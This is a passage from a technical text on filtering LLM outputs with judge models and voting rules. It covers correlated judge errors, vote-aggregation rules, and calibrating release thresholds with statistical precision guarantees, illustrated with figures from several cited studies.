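*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24, so choosing different models reduced the correlation but left much of it.

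### What to measure before choosing

Public rankings cannot show how a validator will perform with a particular generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a validator can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors its generator tends to make. Developers should therefore measure each candidate's *t* and *f* on human-labelled samples of the generator's real outputs, rather than on planted errors or another model's mistakes.

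For a simulated user, recording how often the model succeeds without help is also useful, because a weaker model may be needed if the rate is very high.

If many of the bad outputs a validator accepts contain mistakes it also makes when doing the task itself, a validator with different weaknesses is likely to help more than extra runs of the same one. The same labelled outputs can show which second validator to add. Suppose validators A and B each accept 20 of 100 bad outputs, and 15 of those are the same. Validator C accepts 30, but only 6 of them are ones A also accepts. If the system releases only outputs that both validators accept, adding B to A leaves 15 bad outputs, while adding C leaves 6. C is the better addition despite its higher *f*, as long as the pair doesn't reject too many good outputs.

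## Rules that turn votes into a decision

When a validator runs several times, or several validators check the same output, the system needs a rule for combining the votes. The simplest is an absolute rule, which releases an output if at least *h* of *n* votes are favourable. PyFiXV uses this rule, counting how many of ten simulated repairs match the original. The strictest version requires all *n* votes to be favourable, and the most lenient requires only one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls these pessimistic and optimistic voting.

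If every run has the same probability *p* of voting for an output, and the runs are independent, the probability of release is:

P(release) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *h* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. Using the value of *p* for good outputs gives the true acceptance rate *t*, and using the value for bad outputs gives the false acceptance rate *f*.

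Suppose a simulated student repairs a program 70% of the time with a good explanation and 40% of the time with a bad one, and 80% of the explanations are good. With ten runs per explanation, the results are:

| Favourable votes needed | *t* | *f* | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.9% | 61.8% | 92% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 36.7% | 84% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 85.0% | 16.6% | 71% | 95.3% |
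| 7 | 65.0% | 5.5% | 53% | 97.9% |
| 8 | 38.3% | 1.2% | 31% | 99.2% |

Raising *h* lowers both *t* and *f*, because fewer vote counts qualify for release. In this example *f* falls faster, so precision rises as coverage falls.

The extra runs also seem worthwhile. A single run would give 87.5% precision at 64% coverage, and requiring six votes out of ten improves both. But this is a best case, because real votes from one model are rarely independent.

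### Ten votes from one model

The formula assumes that every bad explanation has the same 40% chance of a favourable vote. In practice, some bad explanations get a favourable vote nearly every time and others hardly ever do. In the extreme case, 40% of bad explanations would get ten favourable votes and the rest would get none. The false acceptance rate would then be 40% for any value of *h*, so nine of the ten runs would be redundant.

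*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) allows for this with a beta-binomial model, in which *p* varies from one output to another. If the correlation between two runs' votes on the same explanation is one third, both among good explanations and among bad ones, then requiring six votes out of ten in the example above gives 89.6% precision at 64% coverage. A single run has the same coverage and is only two percentage points less precise.

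A judge's repeated verdicts on the same input can agree so often that extra votes rarely change the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly agents had reported unfinished work. It judged each of 774 cases eight times from identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 of them. A single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time. The judge was therefore consistent, though not necessarily correct.

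Voting removes random errors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with diminishing gains as evaluations were added. Averaging cannot remove a consistent error, and a majority vote can make one worse. If a judge is wrong about an output 80% of the time, the majority of nine independent runs will be wrong 98% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that repeated voting helped more on coding tasks than on research tasks, because random variation was a bigger problem in coding.

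Votes from a simulated user differ somewhat from repeated verdicts. Phung and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.5, which makes its attempts vary. The number of successes estimates how often GPT-3.5 can repair the program with a given explanation, so ten runs give more information than one.

Varying the input can reduce repeated errors in some kinds of voting. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B sort lists of 16 words, running it 16 times per list and choosing its most common answer. Shuffling the words before each run raised the accuracy of the chosen answer from 57.4% to 78.5%, although individual runs were no more accurate. Shuffling made the wrong answers more varied, so they were less likely to outvote the right one. Votes to accept or reject an output cannot benefit this way, because all the mistaken votes count for the same side.

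Li and Li also show that, under any fixed voting rule, a system can stop as soon as the remaining votes cannot change the decision. If a filter requires six favourable votes out of ten, for example, it can stop after six favourable votes or five unfavourable ones. In their experiments, stopping early saved 28 to 30% of the calls without changing any result.

### Comparing success with and without help

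Any absolute rule, including PyFiXV's, doesn't account for how easy the task was without an explanation. Suppose simulated students repair a program nine times out of ten unaided and six times out of ten with an explanation. A rule that required five successes would release the explanation, even though it probably made the students less likely to succeed.

Phung and colleagues therefore used a relative rule. With *n*₁ successful repairs without the explanation and *n*₂ with it, out of *n* = 10 each, the system releases the hint if:

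*n*₂ ≥ *n*₁, and either *n*₂/*n* ≥ 0.50 or *n*₂/*n* ≥ *n*₁/*n* + 0.25

The first clause blocks explanations that lower the number of successful repairs. On its own, it would be too lenient for hard programs, because an explanation that led to no successful repairs would pass if no unaided repair worked either. The other two clauses prevent this by requiring either that half the aided repairs succeed or that the explanation leads to a large improvement. Because the counts are whole numbers, an improvement of 0.25 means at least three more successes.

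The rule comes down to a minimum number of aided successes for each number of unaided ones:

| Unaided successes (*n*₁) | 0 | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided successes needed (*n*₂) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The 0.25 clause affects only the first two columns. It lets the system release a hint with three or four aided successes if there were no unaided successes, and with four if there was one. Otherwise, the rule requires at least five aided successes, and at least as many aided successes as unaided ones.

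For the palindrome program described at the start, GPT-3.5 succeeded twice without the explanation and six times with it. The rule requires five successes with the explanation when there are two without it, so the system released the hint. For the string-merging program, the system made three attempts at a hint. GPT-3.5 succeeded eight, six and five times without the explanation, and never with it. All three attempts failed the first clause, and they would also have failed an absolute rule requiring five successes with the explanation.

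These cases were clear-cut, but with only ten runs on each side, less extreme results depend heavily on chance. If an explanation has no effect and the simulated student succeeds half the time either way, the two counts will be equal 17.6% of the time and the aided count will be higher 41.2% of the time. The first clause accepts ties, so the explanation passes it 58.8% of the time.

The next table gives the probability of release for other explanations, assuming independent runs. The last column applies an absolute rule that requires five aided successes out of ten.

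| Success rate without and with the explanation | First clause only | Whole relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 50%, then 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful: 80%, then 50% | 11% | 11% | 62% |
| No effect: 20% | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| No effect: 50% | 59% | 49% | 62% |
| No effect: 80% | 61% | 61% | 99% |
| Helpful: 20%, then 60% | 99% | 88% | 83% |

The relative rule mainly filters out harmful explanations. Its advantage over the absolute rule is greatest when a program is easy to repair and the explanation makes the repair harder. It also filters out most useless explanations of hard programs, because few repairs succeed even with the explanation. But when GPT-3.5 can repair the program without an explanation at least half the time, the rule lets a useless explanation through about half the time or more.

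The system may be stricter than this calculation suggests, because GPT-3.5 can also refuse to use an explanation. An incorrect explanation could therefore fail even if it would not have affected GPT-3.5's repairs.

A developer could instead require at least three more successes with the explanation than without it in every case. At a 50% success rate, a useless explanation would pass 13% of the time instead of 49%. But an explanation that raised the success rate from 50% to 80% would pass only 60% of the time instead of 95%. And if eight or more unaided repairs succeeded, no explanation could pass, because three more successes would exceed the number of runs. More runs would reduce the role of chance but would not remove this limit. Phung and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their rule.

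### Majority and unanimity on a panel

A panel of different models can use the same kind of absolute rule, with one vote per model. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to screen models' answers to unsolved questions. They could not score those answers, so they tested their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have known solutions. The panel consisted of five models that are now old (o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the same five had written the answers.

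Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority raised precision from 18.0% to 25.0% and cut recall from 90.8% to 32.3%. These percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct. The majority accepted 59 correct answers and 269 wrong ones, while the unanimous panel accepted 21 and 63. Unanimity rejected 206 more wrong answers than the majority did, but also 38 more correct ones. Three quarters of the answers it accepted were still wrong because so few of the 500 were correct.

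Five runs of o3, the panel's strongest member, with a majority rule had 25.9% precision and 56.9% recall, and beat the unanimous panel on both measures with the same number of calls. Nie and colleagues suggest that the weaker models diluted the stronger ones' votes.

Requiring all five o3 runs to agree lost too much recall for a small gain in precision. Recall fell to 13.8%, while precision rose only to 26.5%. The rule accepted only 34 answers, nine of them correct, so even that gain is uncertain.

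The most precise validator in the study combined different checks. It inferred a question from the answer and compared that question with the real one, looked for errors of fact and logic, and then judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check, using both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accepted an answer only if every check passed. Its precision was 40.0% and its recall 24.6%. Compared with the unanimous panel, it accepted five fewer correct answers and 39 fewer wrong ones.

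Newer models show the same trade-off on an easier task. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B grade 1,000 proofs, about a third of which human graders had passed. Each judge could compare the proof with a correct one. A majority rule had 74.4% precision and 91.2% recall, while a rule that required unanimity had 85.5% precision and 77.7% recall. By these figures, the unanimity rule rejected 62 more bad proofs and 46 more good ones.

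Much of the strictness came from one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which alone had 81.5% precision and 81.2% recall. Adding the other two judges raised precision by four points and lowered recall by about three and a half. Grayzel had noticed the advantage of unanimity while analysing the data, and predicted that it would agree with the human graders more often than any other rule on 600 proofs not used in earlier exploration. It only tied with the other panel rules on agreement, but its precision was again higher than the majority rule's (86.1% compared with 77.6%).

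Under unanimity, adding a judge cannot raise *t* or *f*, because a new judge can only block outputs that the others would have released. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) argue that unanimity suits the review of generated database queries, because a wrong query may silently corrupt later decisions, while a rejected one can go to a human. They tested all 63 panels that can be drawn from six open models. Small unanimous panels of strong models reduced false acceptances and still passed many correct queries, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

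Ullah and Serwadda score each panel by *t* − *f*, but the panel with the highest score is not always the most precise. In the earlier worked example, the lenient setting scores 60 points and the more precise strict setting scores 55.

### What agreement is worth

Unanimous judges can be wrong much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, and each was right about 68% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still useful for finding reliable verdicts.

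More elaborate voting rules have done little to correct for errors that judges share. Giving accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested two rules that discount votes from judges likely to share errors. On eight sets of fact-checking examples, neither rule was more precise overall than ranking outputs by the size of the majority.

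Adding independent judges does not always improve the decision either. That paper's panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time on one test. A larger panel, which included weaker open models, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right 91.5% of the time. The weaker models made more mistakes, although their mistakes were different.

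Changing the prompt instead of the model adds even less independent evidence. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so voting can be worthwhile even when most of the votes are redundant.

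### A veto by a minority

When most judges are lenient, a majority vote will be lenient too. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto on their 14 judges of programming feedback. The rule labels feedback invalid if at least four judges reject it. They chose this threshold using human labels. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while a majority rule rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

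If all 14 judges vote, a veto by four is the same as requiring 11 votes in favour. The rules differ when votes are missing, as 9.7% were in this study. Suppose ten judges accept an item, two reject it and two return nothing usable. The veto rule releases the item because only two judges rejected it, but the 11-vote rule withholds it. Most of the feedback was valid, so counting missing votes as rejections caused many errors.

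The veto rule tolerates missing votes, which could be dangerous in a filter. If enough judges fail to respond, a bad output can pass because too few judges are left to veto it. If none respond, every output passes. A system that puts precision first could require a minimum number of usable votes before it releases an output.

Jain and colleagues used the veto only to estimate the share of each generator's outputs that were good. After they repaired some of the missing votes, the veto's estimates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority rule. Wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out in such an estimate, but in a filter each one discards a good output or keeps a bad one.

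If 92.5% of outputs were good, the veto's error rates imply that it would release 93.5% of all outputs and raise precision to about 94.5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would stop 23 bad ones and withhold 42 good ones. A majority rule could not exceed 93.9% precision even if it accepted every good output. The veto is therefore a better filter than the majority, but two points of precision is a small gain for 14 calls per output.

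A stricter rule would let any single judge veto an output. The 14 judges unanimously accepted 58% of the valid feedback and 26% of the invalid. Assuming the same share of good outputs, this rule would have about 96% precision but only 56% coverage, and it would withhold seven good outputs for every bad one it stopped.

The table compares the panels as filters. The figures for the last two rows are calculations from Jain and colleagues' published rates.

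| Panel and rule | Good rate | *t*/*f* | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, majority of 5 | 13% | 1.5 | 66% | 18.0% |
| Nie and colleagues, all 5 | 13% | 2.2 | 17% | 25.0% |
| Grayzel, majority of 3 | 34% | 5.6 | 42% | 74.4% |
| Grayzel, all 3 | 34% | 11 | 31% | 85.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, veto by 4 of 14 | 92.5% | 1.4 | 94% | 94.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, all 14 | 92.5% | 2.2 | 56% | about 96% |

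Jain and colleagues' veto had the highest precision of the six panels but the lowest *t*/*f*, meaning it was the worst at telling good outputs from bad ones. Its precision was high because the generators were already right 92.5% of the time. Grayzel's unanimous panel made the odds that a released output was good about eleven times higher. The same ratio would have given about 63% precision instead of 25% on Nie and colleagues' answers, though judges without a correct solution to compare against would be unlikely to achieve it.

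## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Every voting rule has a threshold that the developer must choose, such as how many favourable votes an output needs before the system releases it. The developer can calculate the threshold from the harm done by bad and missing outputs, or set a target precision and use labelled outputs to find a threshold that meets it.

### Weighing bad outputs against missing ones

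Suppose a good hint costs nothing, a missing hint costs 1 and a bad hint costs 10. If a hint has a probability *p* of being good, releasing it costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, while withholding it costs 1. Releasing is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 90%. In general, the system should release an output if:

*p* ≥ 1 − (cost of withholding / cost of a bad release)

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It does not require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

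The bar applies to each output separately, so it is stricter than the same figure for precision. In the earlier example of ten simulated repairs, requiring at least five successes gave 91.2% precision. But explanations with exactly five successes were good only 67% of the time, and those with exactly six, 88% of the time. Explanations with seven or more successes raised the average above 90%. With a bar of 90%, Chow's rule would therefore require at least seven successes.

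In practice, developers rarely know the probabilities or the costs. They can put estimated probabilities into the formula, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Costs can be just as hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car's autopilot, where it is difficult to assign a cost to handing control back to the driver. Many developers therefore choose a target precision instead.

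### Picking the best of 30 settings

PyFiXV, the system that explains syntax errors, lets educators choose the target. Phung and colleagues divided each set of 240 programs into 120 that supplied example explanations, 60 for calibration and 60 for testing. They did this four times with different test programs, so that they tested every program once.

On the calibration programs, they tried 30 settings, combining three temperatures for the simulated student (0.3, 0.5 and 0.8) with every threshold from one to ten matching repairs. They kept the setting with the highest coverage among those with at least 70% precision. If none reached 70%, they kept the one with the highest precision.

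PyFiXV met the target on both sets of test programs. The researchers calibrated the filter that withheld long explanations to the same target, choosing from 18 length limits, but it missed by about 21 percentage points on TigerJython and 8 on Codeforces. A setting can therefore look good enough on the calibration labels and do much worse on new programs.

One reason is that few of the labels count towards the estimate of precision. PyFiXV released feedback for about 31% of the TigerJython programs, so 60 calibration programs would give only about 19 released outputs. Suppose a setting releases 20 outputs and its true precision is 60%. There is a one in four chance that at least 14 of those outputs will be good and the setting will appear to meet a 70% target.

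Trying more settings makes it more likely that at least one will appear to meet the target by chance. With three independent settings like this one, that would happen 58% of the time. PyFiXV's 30 settings were not independent, because they all used the same programs and the thresholds at each temperature used the same votes. But choosing among them still favours settings that did well on the calibration programs by chance. Preferring high coverage makes this worse, because the loosest setting that passes often only just passes.

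Testing the chosen setting on separate labelled outputs, as Phung and colleagues did, can reveal the problem. But they used the test labels to choose the thresholds for their published trade-off curves, so the curves show the best trade-off a developer could hope for.

### How many labels a target takes

A threshold can do well on the calibration labels by luck, so a developer can require a safety margin. If 5% of a filter's released outputs are bad, the probability that *n* randomly chosen releases include no bad ones is 0.95^*n*, which is 10.5% for 44 releases and 9.9% for 45. A developer therefore needs at least 45 released outputs with no errors to certify 95% precision with 90% confidence, meaning that a filter with a true precision of 95% or less would pass at most 10% of the time.

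If some of the labelled releases are bad, the developer needs more of them:

| Bad outputs among the releases | Releases needed | Observed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 100% |
| 1 | 77 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 105 | 98.1% |
| 5 | 184 | 97.3% |

A developer needs even more labels because people must also label outputs that the filter would withhold. At PyFiXV's 31% coverage, getting 45 releases would take about 145 labelled programs. With only 19 releases, a developer could certify at most 89% precision, even if all 19 were good. Certifying PyFiXV's 70% target with 90% confidence would require at least 17 of the 19 to be good.

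The same calculation shows that small evaluations can establish little about precision. In the hint study's algorithm exercises, 18 of the 19 released hints were good. Even if the tested programs were a random sample of the ones students write, this result would show with 90% confidence only that precision was above about 81%.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned this calculation into a procedure for choosing a threshold. Judge models compared two texts and predicted which one people would prefer, and the system released a prediction only if the judge's confidence reached the threshold. A prediction counted as good if it matched the choice of most human annotators.

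The system measured confidence by simulating several annotators with the same model. Each simulated annotator was a prompt containing up to five examples of a person's choices, followed by the new pair of texts. The system then averaged the probabilities the model gave each answer across the prompts. If the annotators disagreed, the average was close to 50% and the confidence was low.

This worked better than using the probability from a single prompt. On pairs of chatbot answers, it reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its rate of agreement with people from 21.7 percentage points to 9.5. Most of the improvement came from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating individual people, since the gap was still only 11.3 points when the researchers gave the examples random labels.

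The next step is to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the calibration verdicts it would release, *n*, and the number of those that are wrong, *k*. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the largest *R* that satisfies:

P(*k* or fewer errors in *n* verdicts, if the error rate is *R*) ≥ δ

Here δ is the chance of failure the developer will accept, such as 10%. The threshold passes if the upper bound is no higher than the target error rate.

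The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. In this invented example, people have labelled 200 outputs, the target error rate is 10% and δ is also 10%:

| Votes needed | Released | Bad | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 7.4% | Pass |
| 9 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | Pass |
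| 8 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% | 8.7% | Pass |
| 7 | 115 | 8 | 7.0% | 11.1% | Fail |
| 6 | 135 | 13 | 9.6% | Not tested | |

The procedure requires eight votes, which gives 45% coverage. A developer who looked only at the observed error rates would require six votes and get 68% coverage, but would have much less assurance that the true error rate was below 10%.

Testing in this order makes the usual correction for trying many thresholds unnecessary. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too loose only if it passes the first one in the sequence whose true error rate is above the target. The probability of that is at most δ, however many thresholds come later.

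The strictest threshold must still release enough labelled outputs to pass. For a 10% error target, that means at least 22 if none are errors. If it released only ten, it would fail even with no errors, and the search would stop immediately.

The search also works best if higher confidence reliably means fewer errors. If a judge makes several mistakes with high confidence, the search may stop before it reaches looser thresholds that would have passed. This reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds because the search stops at the first failure. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that higher confidence may not reliably mean fewer errors, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

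According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), existing guarantees for judge models cover only choices between two texts. But the calculation needs only a score for each output and a label for whether releasing it would be a mistake, so a developer could apply it to a hint filter by labelling hints as good or bad.

### How often the target was met

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on TL;DR, a dataset of people's preferences between summaries. They used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, all of which are now old. They randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time using 500 labelled comparisons for calibration and others for testing. They set the target at 90% agreement with people and δ at 10%.

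| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, plain estimate from the labels | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with the guaranteed procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The plain estimate used the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration labels. Even with 500 labels, it failed in about half of the runs, because a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample is about as likely as not to miss it on another. The guaranteed procedure was much more reliable and had almost the same coverage, but it used three judges instead of one, so the comparison is not exact.

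The results were similar on ChatArena, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. The procedure met a target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs, at 63.2% coverage. The plain estimate with GPT-4 met it in 54.4% of runs, at 60.9% coverage.

Using more simulated annotators raised coverage slightly but cost much more. These are the ChatArena results with the same target, where a cost of 1 means one GPT-4 verdict for every case:

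| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 90.8% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 90.3% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 91.0% | 2.85 |

Using five annotators instead of one cost more than four times as much and added 2.3 percentage points of coverage. Reliability barely changed because the threshold adjusts to the quality of the score, so a worse score makes the filter withhold more outputs.

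The three judges worked as a cascade. Mistral-7B judged each case first, and the case went to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 only if the cheaper judge was not confident enough. The procedure set each judge's threshold using the calibration cases that earlier judges had left undecided. It divided δ equally among the three judges to keep the total chance of failure within 10%.

With a lower target of 80% on ChatArena and one simulated annotator per judge, the cascade covered 77.6% of cases at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker Mixtral-8×7B reduced coverage to 68.3% and cost to 12.6% of the same baseline. Both cascades met the target in over 90% of runs, while GPT-4 without a filter met it in 13.9% of runs.

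Some of the withheld cases were difficult for people too. On average, 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority answer in the cases the cascade withheld, compared with 90.2% in those it decided. A better judge might therefore recover only part of the missing coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries to recover some of it by having an uncertain judge search the web for evidence and reassess the case. The judge abstains only if it is still uncertain.

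### High probability or on average

Geifman and El-Yaniv had already used the same upper bound to filter the predictions of image classifiers. Their algorithm tests a threshold near the middle of the range, then tries a looser one if it passes or a stricter one if it fails. With *m* labels, it makes about log₂(*m*) tests and divides δ equally among them.

This division makes each test harder to pass. With 500 labels, the algorithm makes nine tests, so a total δ of 10% leaves about 1.1% for each. Certifying 95% precision then takes at least 88 error-free releases instead of 45. A developer choosing among PyFiXV's 30 settings would need 112 error-free releases if they divided δ among all 30. If they instead tested the thresholds at each temperature from strictest to loosest, they would divide δ only three ways, so 67 would be enough.

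Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 labelled photographs, enough to set δ at 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, they got the 0.9% error rate at 79% coverage mentioned earlier. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

Both procedures guarantee that, with high probability, the chosen threshold will meet the target on future outputs from the same source. The method in *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead chooses which outputs in a batch to release, and guarantees a limit on the average share of released outputs that are bad.

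The method first trains a model to predict whether an output is good, using some of the labelled examples. It keeps the rest for calibration. For each new output, it calculates a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that scored at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration outputs)

A low p-value means that few bad calibration outputs scored as high as the new one. The method sorts the *m* outputs in the batch from lowest to highest p-value. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most α × *k*/*m*, where α is the target error rate, and releases the first *k* outputs.

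Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions. With a 5% limit on the average share of bad answers, it released about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough, with only 30% of them used for calibration.

The guarantee depends on the labels being accurate. An automatic measure of word overlap labelled the answers, and it marked "Kit Kat Klub" wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat". Calibration counts these labelling mistakes as errors by the generator.

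| Method | What it limits | Guarantee | How it handles many thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate among released predictions | With high probability | Divides δ among the tests |
| Jung and colleagues | Error rate among released verdicts | With high probability | Tests from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure |
| Gui and colleagues | Share of bad outputs among those released from a batch | On average | Calculates a cutoff for each batch |

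An average guarantee allows some calibration sets to produce too many bad releases if others produce few enough to compensate. A developer who calibrates once and runs the filter for months has only one calibration set, so a high-probability guarantee is more useful. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a newer method with such a guarantee. COIN also sets thresholds using upper confidence bounds.

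The average guarantee is also weaker for a system that handles one request at a time. Each batch then contains one output, and a withheld output counts as a batch with no errors. A 5% limit then means at most 5% of all requests get a bad output. If the system released outputs for only 20% of requests, a quarter of those outputs could be bad. With larger batches that nearly always include some released outputs, the limit is much closer to a limit on selective risk.

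### When an overall guarantee fails a group

Even when a high-probability guarantee holds, some recipients can get poor results. Suppose a system releases 900 hints about common bugs, of which 98% are good, and 100 about rare bugs, of which 70% are good. Overall precision is 95.2%, which meets a 95% target, but students with rare bugs get a bad hint 30% of the time. If half of the released hints were about rare bugs, precision would fall to 84% with the same filter.

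Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when hard questions become more common. They calibrated filters for three small open models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. They then tested the filters on a mixture in which half the questions were hard.

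| Model | Trials over the 10% limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, separate thresholds by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The researchers first defined difficulty using the filter's own confidence score, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's scores instead, a single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31 to 39% of trials, compared with 2 to 7% for separate thresholds.

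Even without a change in difficulty, when the calibration and test questions came from the same mixture, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9 to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. Part of the reason may be that the procedure tested 100 thresholds and chose the loosest that passed, without allowing for the number tested. Random variation in the test questions may also have contributed.

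Salem and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each group and divide δ among the groups. If an output does not pass its own group's threshold, the system tries the threshold for a broader group. On the original mixture, none of the 500 trials exceeded the limit for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. But coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma-3-4B.

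Separate guarantees for small groups require many labels. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 29 error-free releases. If they divide δ among five groups, each group needs 44. A teacher who wants separate guarantees for 20 exercises could need thousands of labels, so it may be better to group exercises that produce similar errors.

### When the system or its requests change

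All these guarantees assume that the calibration outputs are like the ones the filter will check later. This assumption can fail when a developer changes the generator, the prompt or the kind of request, but some changes do more harm than others.

Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on texts from one group of generators and tested them on texts from others. With targets between 75% and 90%, the procedure still met the target in at least 90.7% of runs. At the 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, down from 63.2% when the generators had not changed. The result is encouraging, but both sets of texts came from ChatArena, so the requests were of the same kind.

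Changing the prompt can do more damage. Salem and colleagues calibrated a filter for Qwen3-4B using one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among released answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with answers from the new prompt reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. With a more formally worded prompt, the error rate stayed within the limit, at 7.8%. Developers should recheck the threshold after any change to the prompt, since it is hard to predict which changes matter.

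A threshold from another task can also be too strict. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold calibrated on the harder MMLU-Pro questions covered only 28.8% of the science questions. Calibrating on labelled science questions gave much higher coverage once there were enough labels. With 25 labels, the procedure could not certify any threshold, so coverage was zero. Coverage rose to 27.7% with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100 and 68.2% with 250. Doubling to 500 labels added only about two points.

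Careless labelling can greatly reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. Reversing 10% reduced it to 8.5%. Most answers above the threshold were correct, so the random reversals mostly marked correct answers as wrong and made the filter look worse than it was. Labellers who consistently overlooked a certain kind of error would instead make the filter too lenient.

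If new labels are unavailable, a developer can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new requests. For example, if hard requests become twice as common, each hard calibration example counts twice as much. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends a risk guarantee to such reweighting, but large weights may require a larger calibration set because a few examples then dominate the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but usually biases it. In Salem and colleagues' test, reweighting the MMLU-Pro examples raised coverage of the science questions from 28.8% to 37.8%, a smaller gain than they got from 100 new labels.

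## How much the results depend on the parameters

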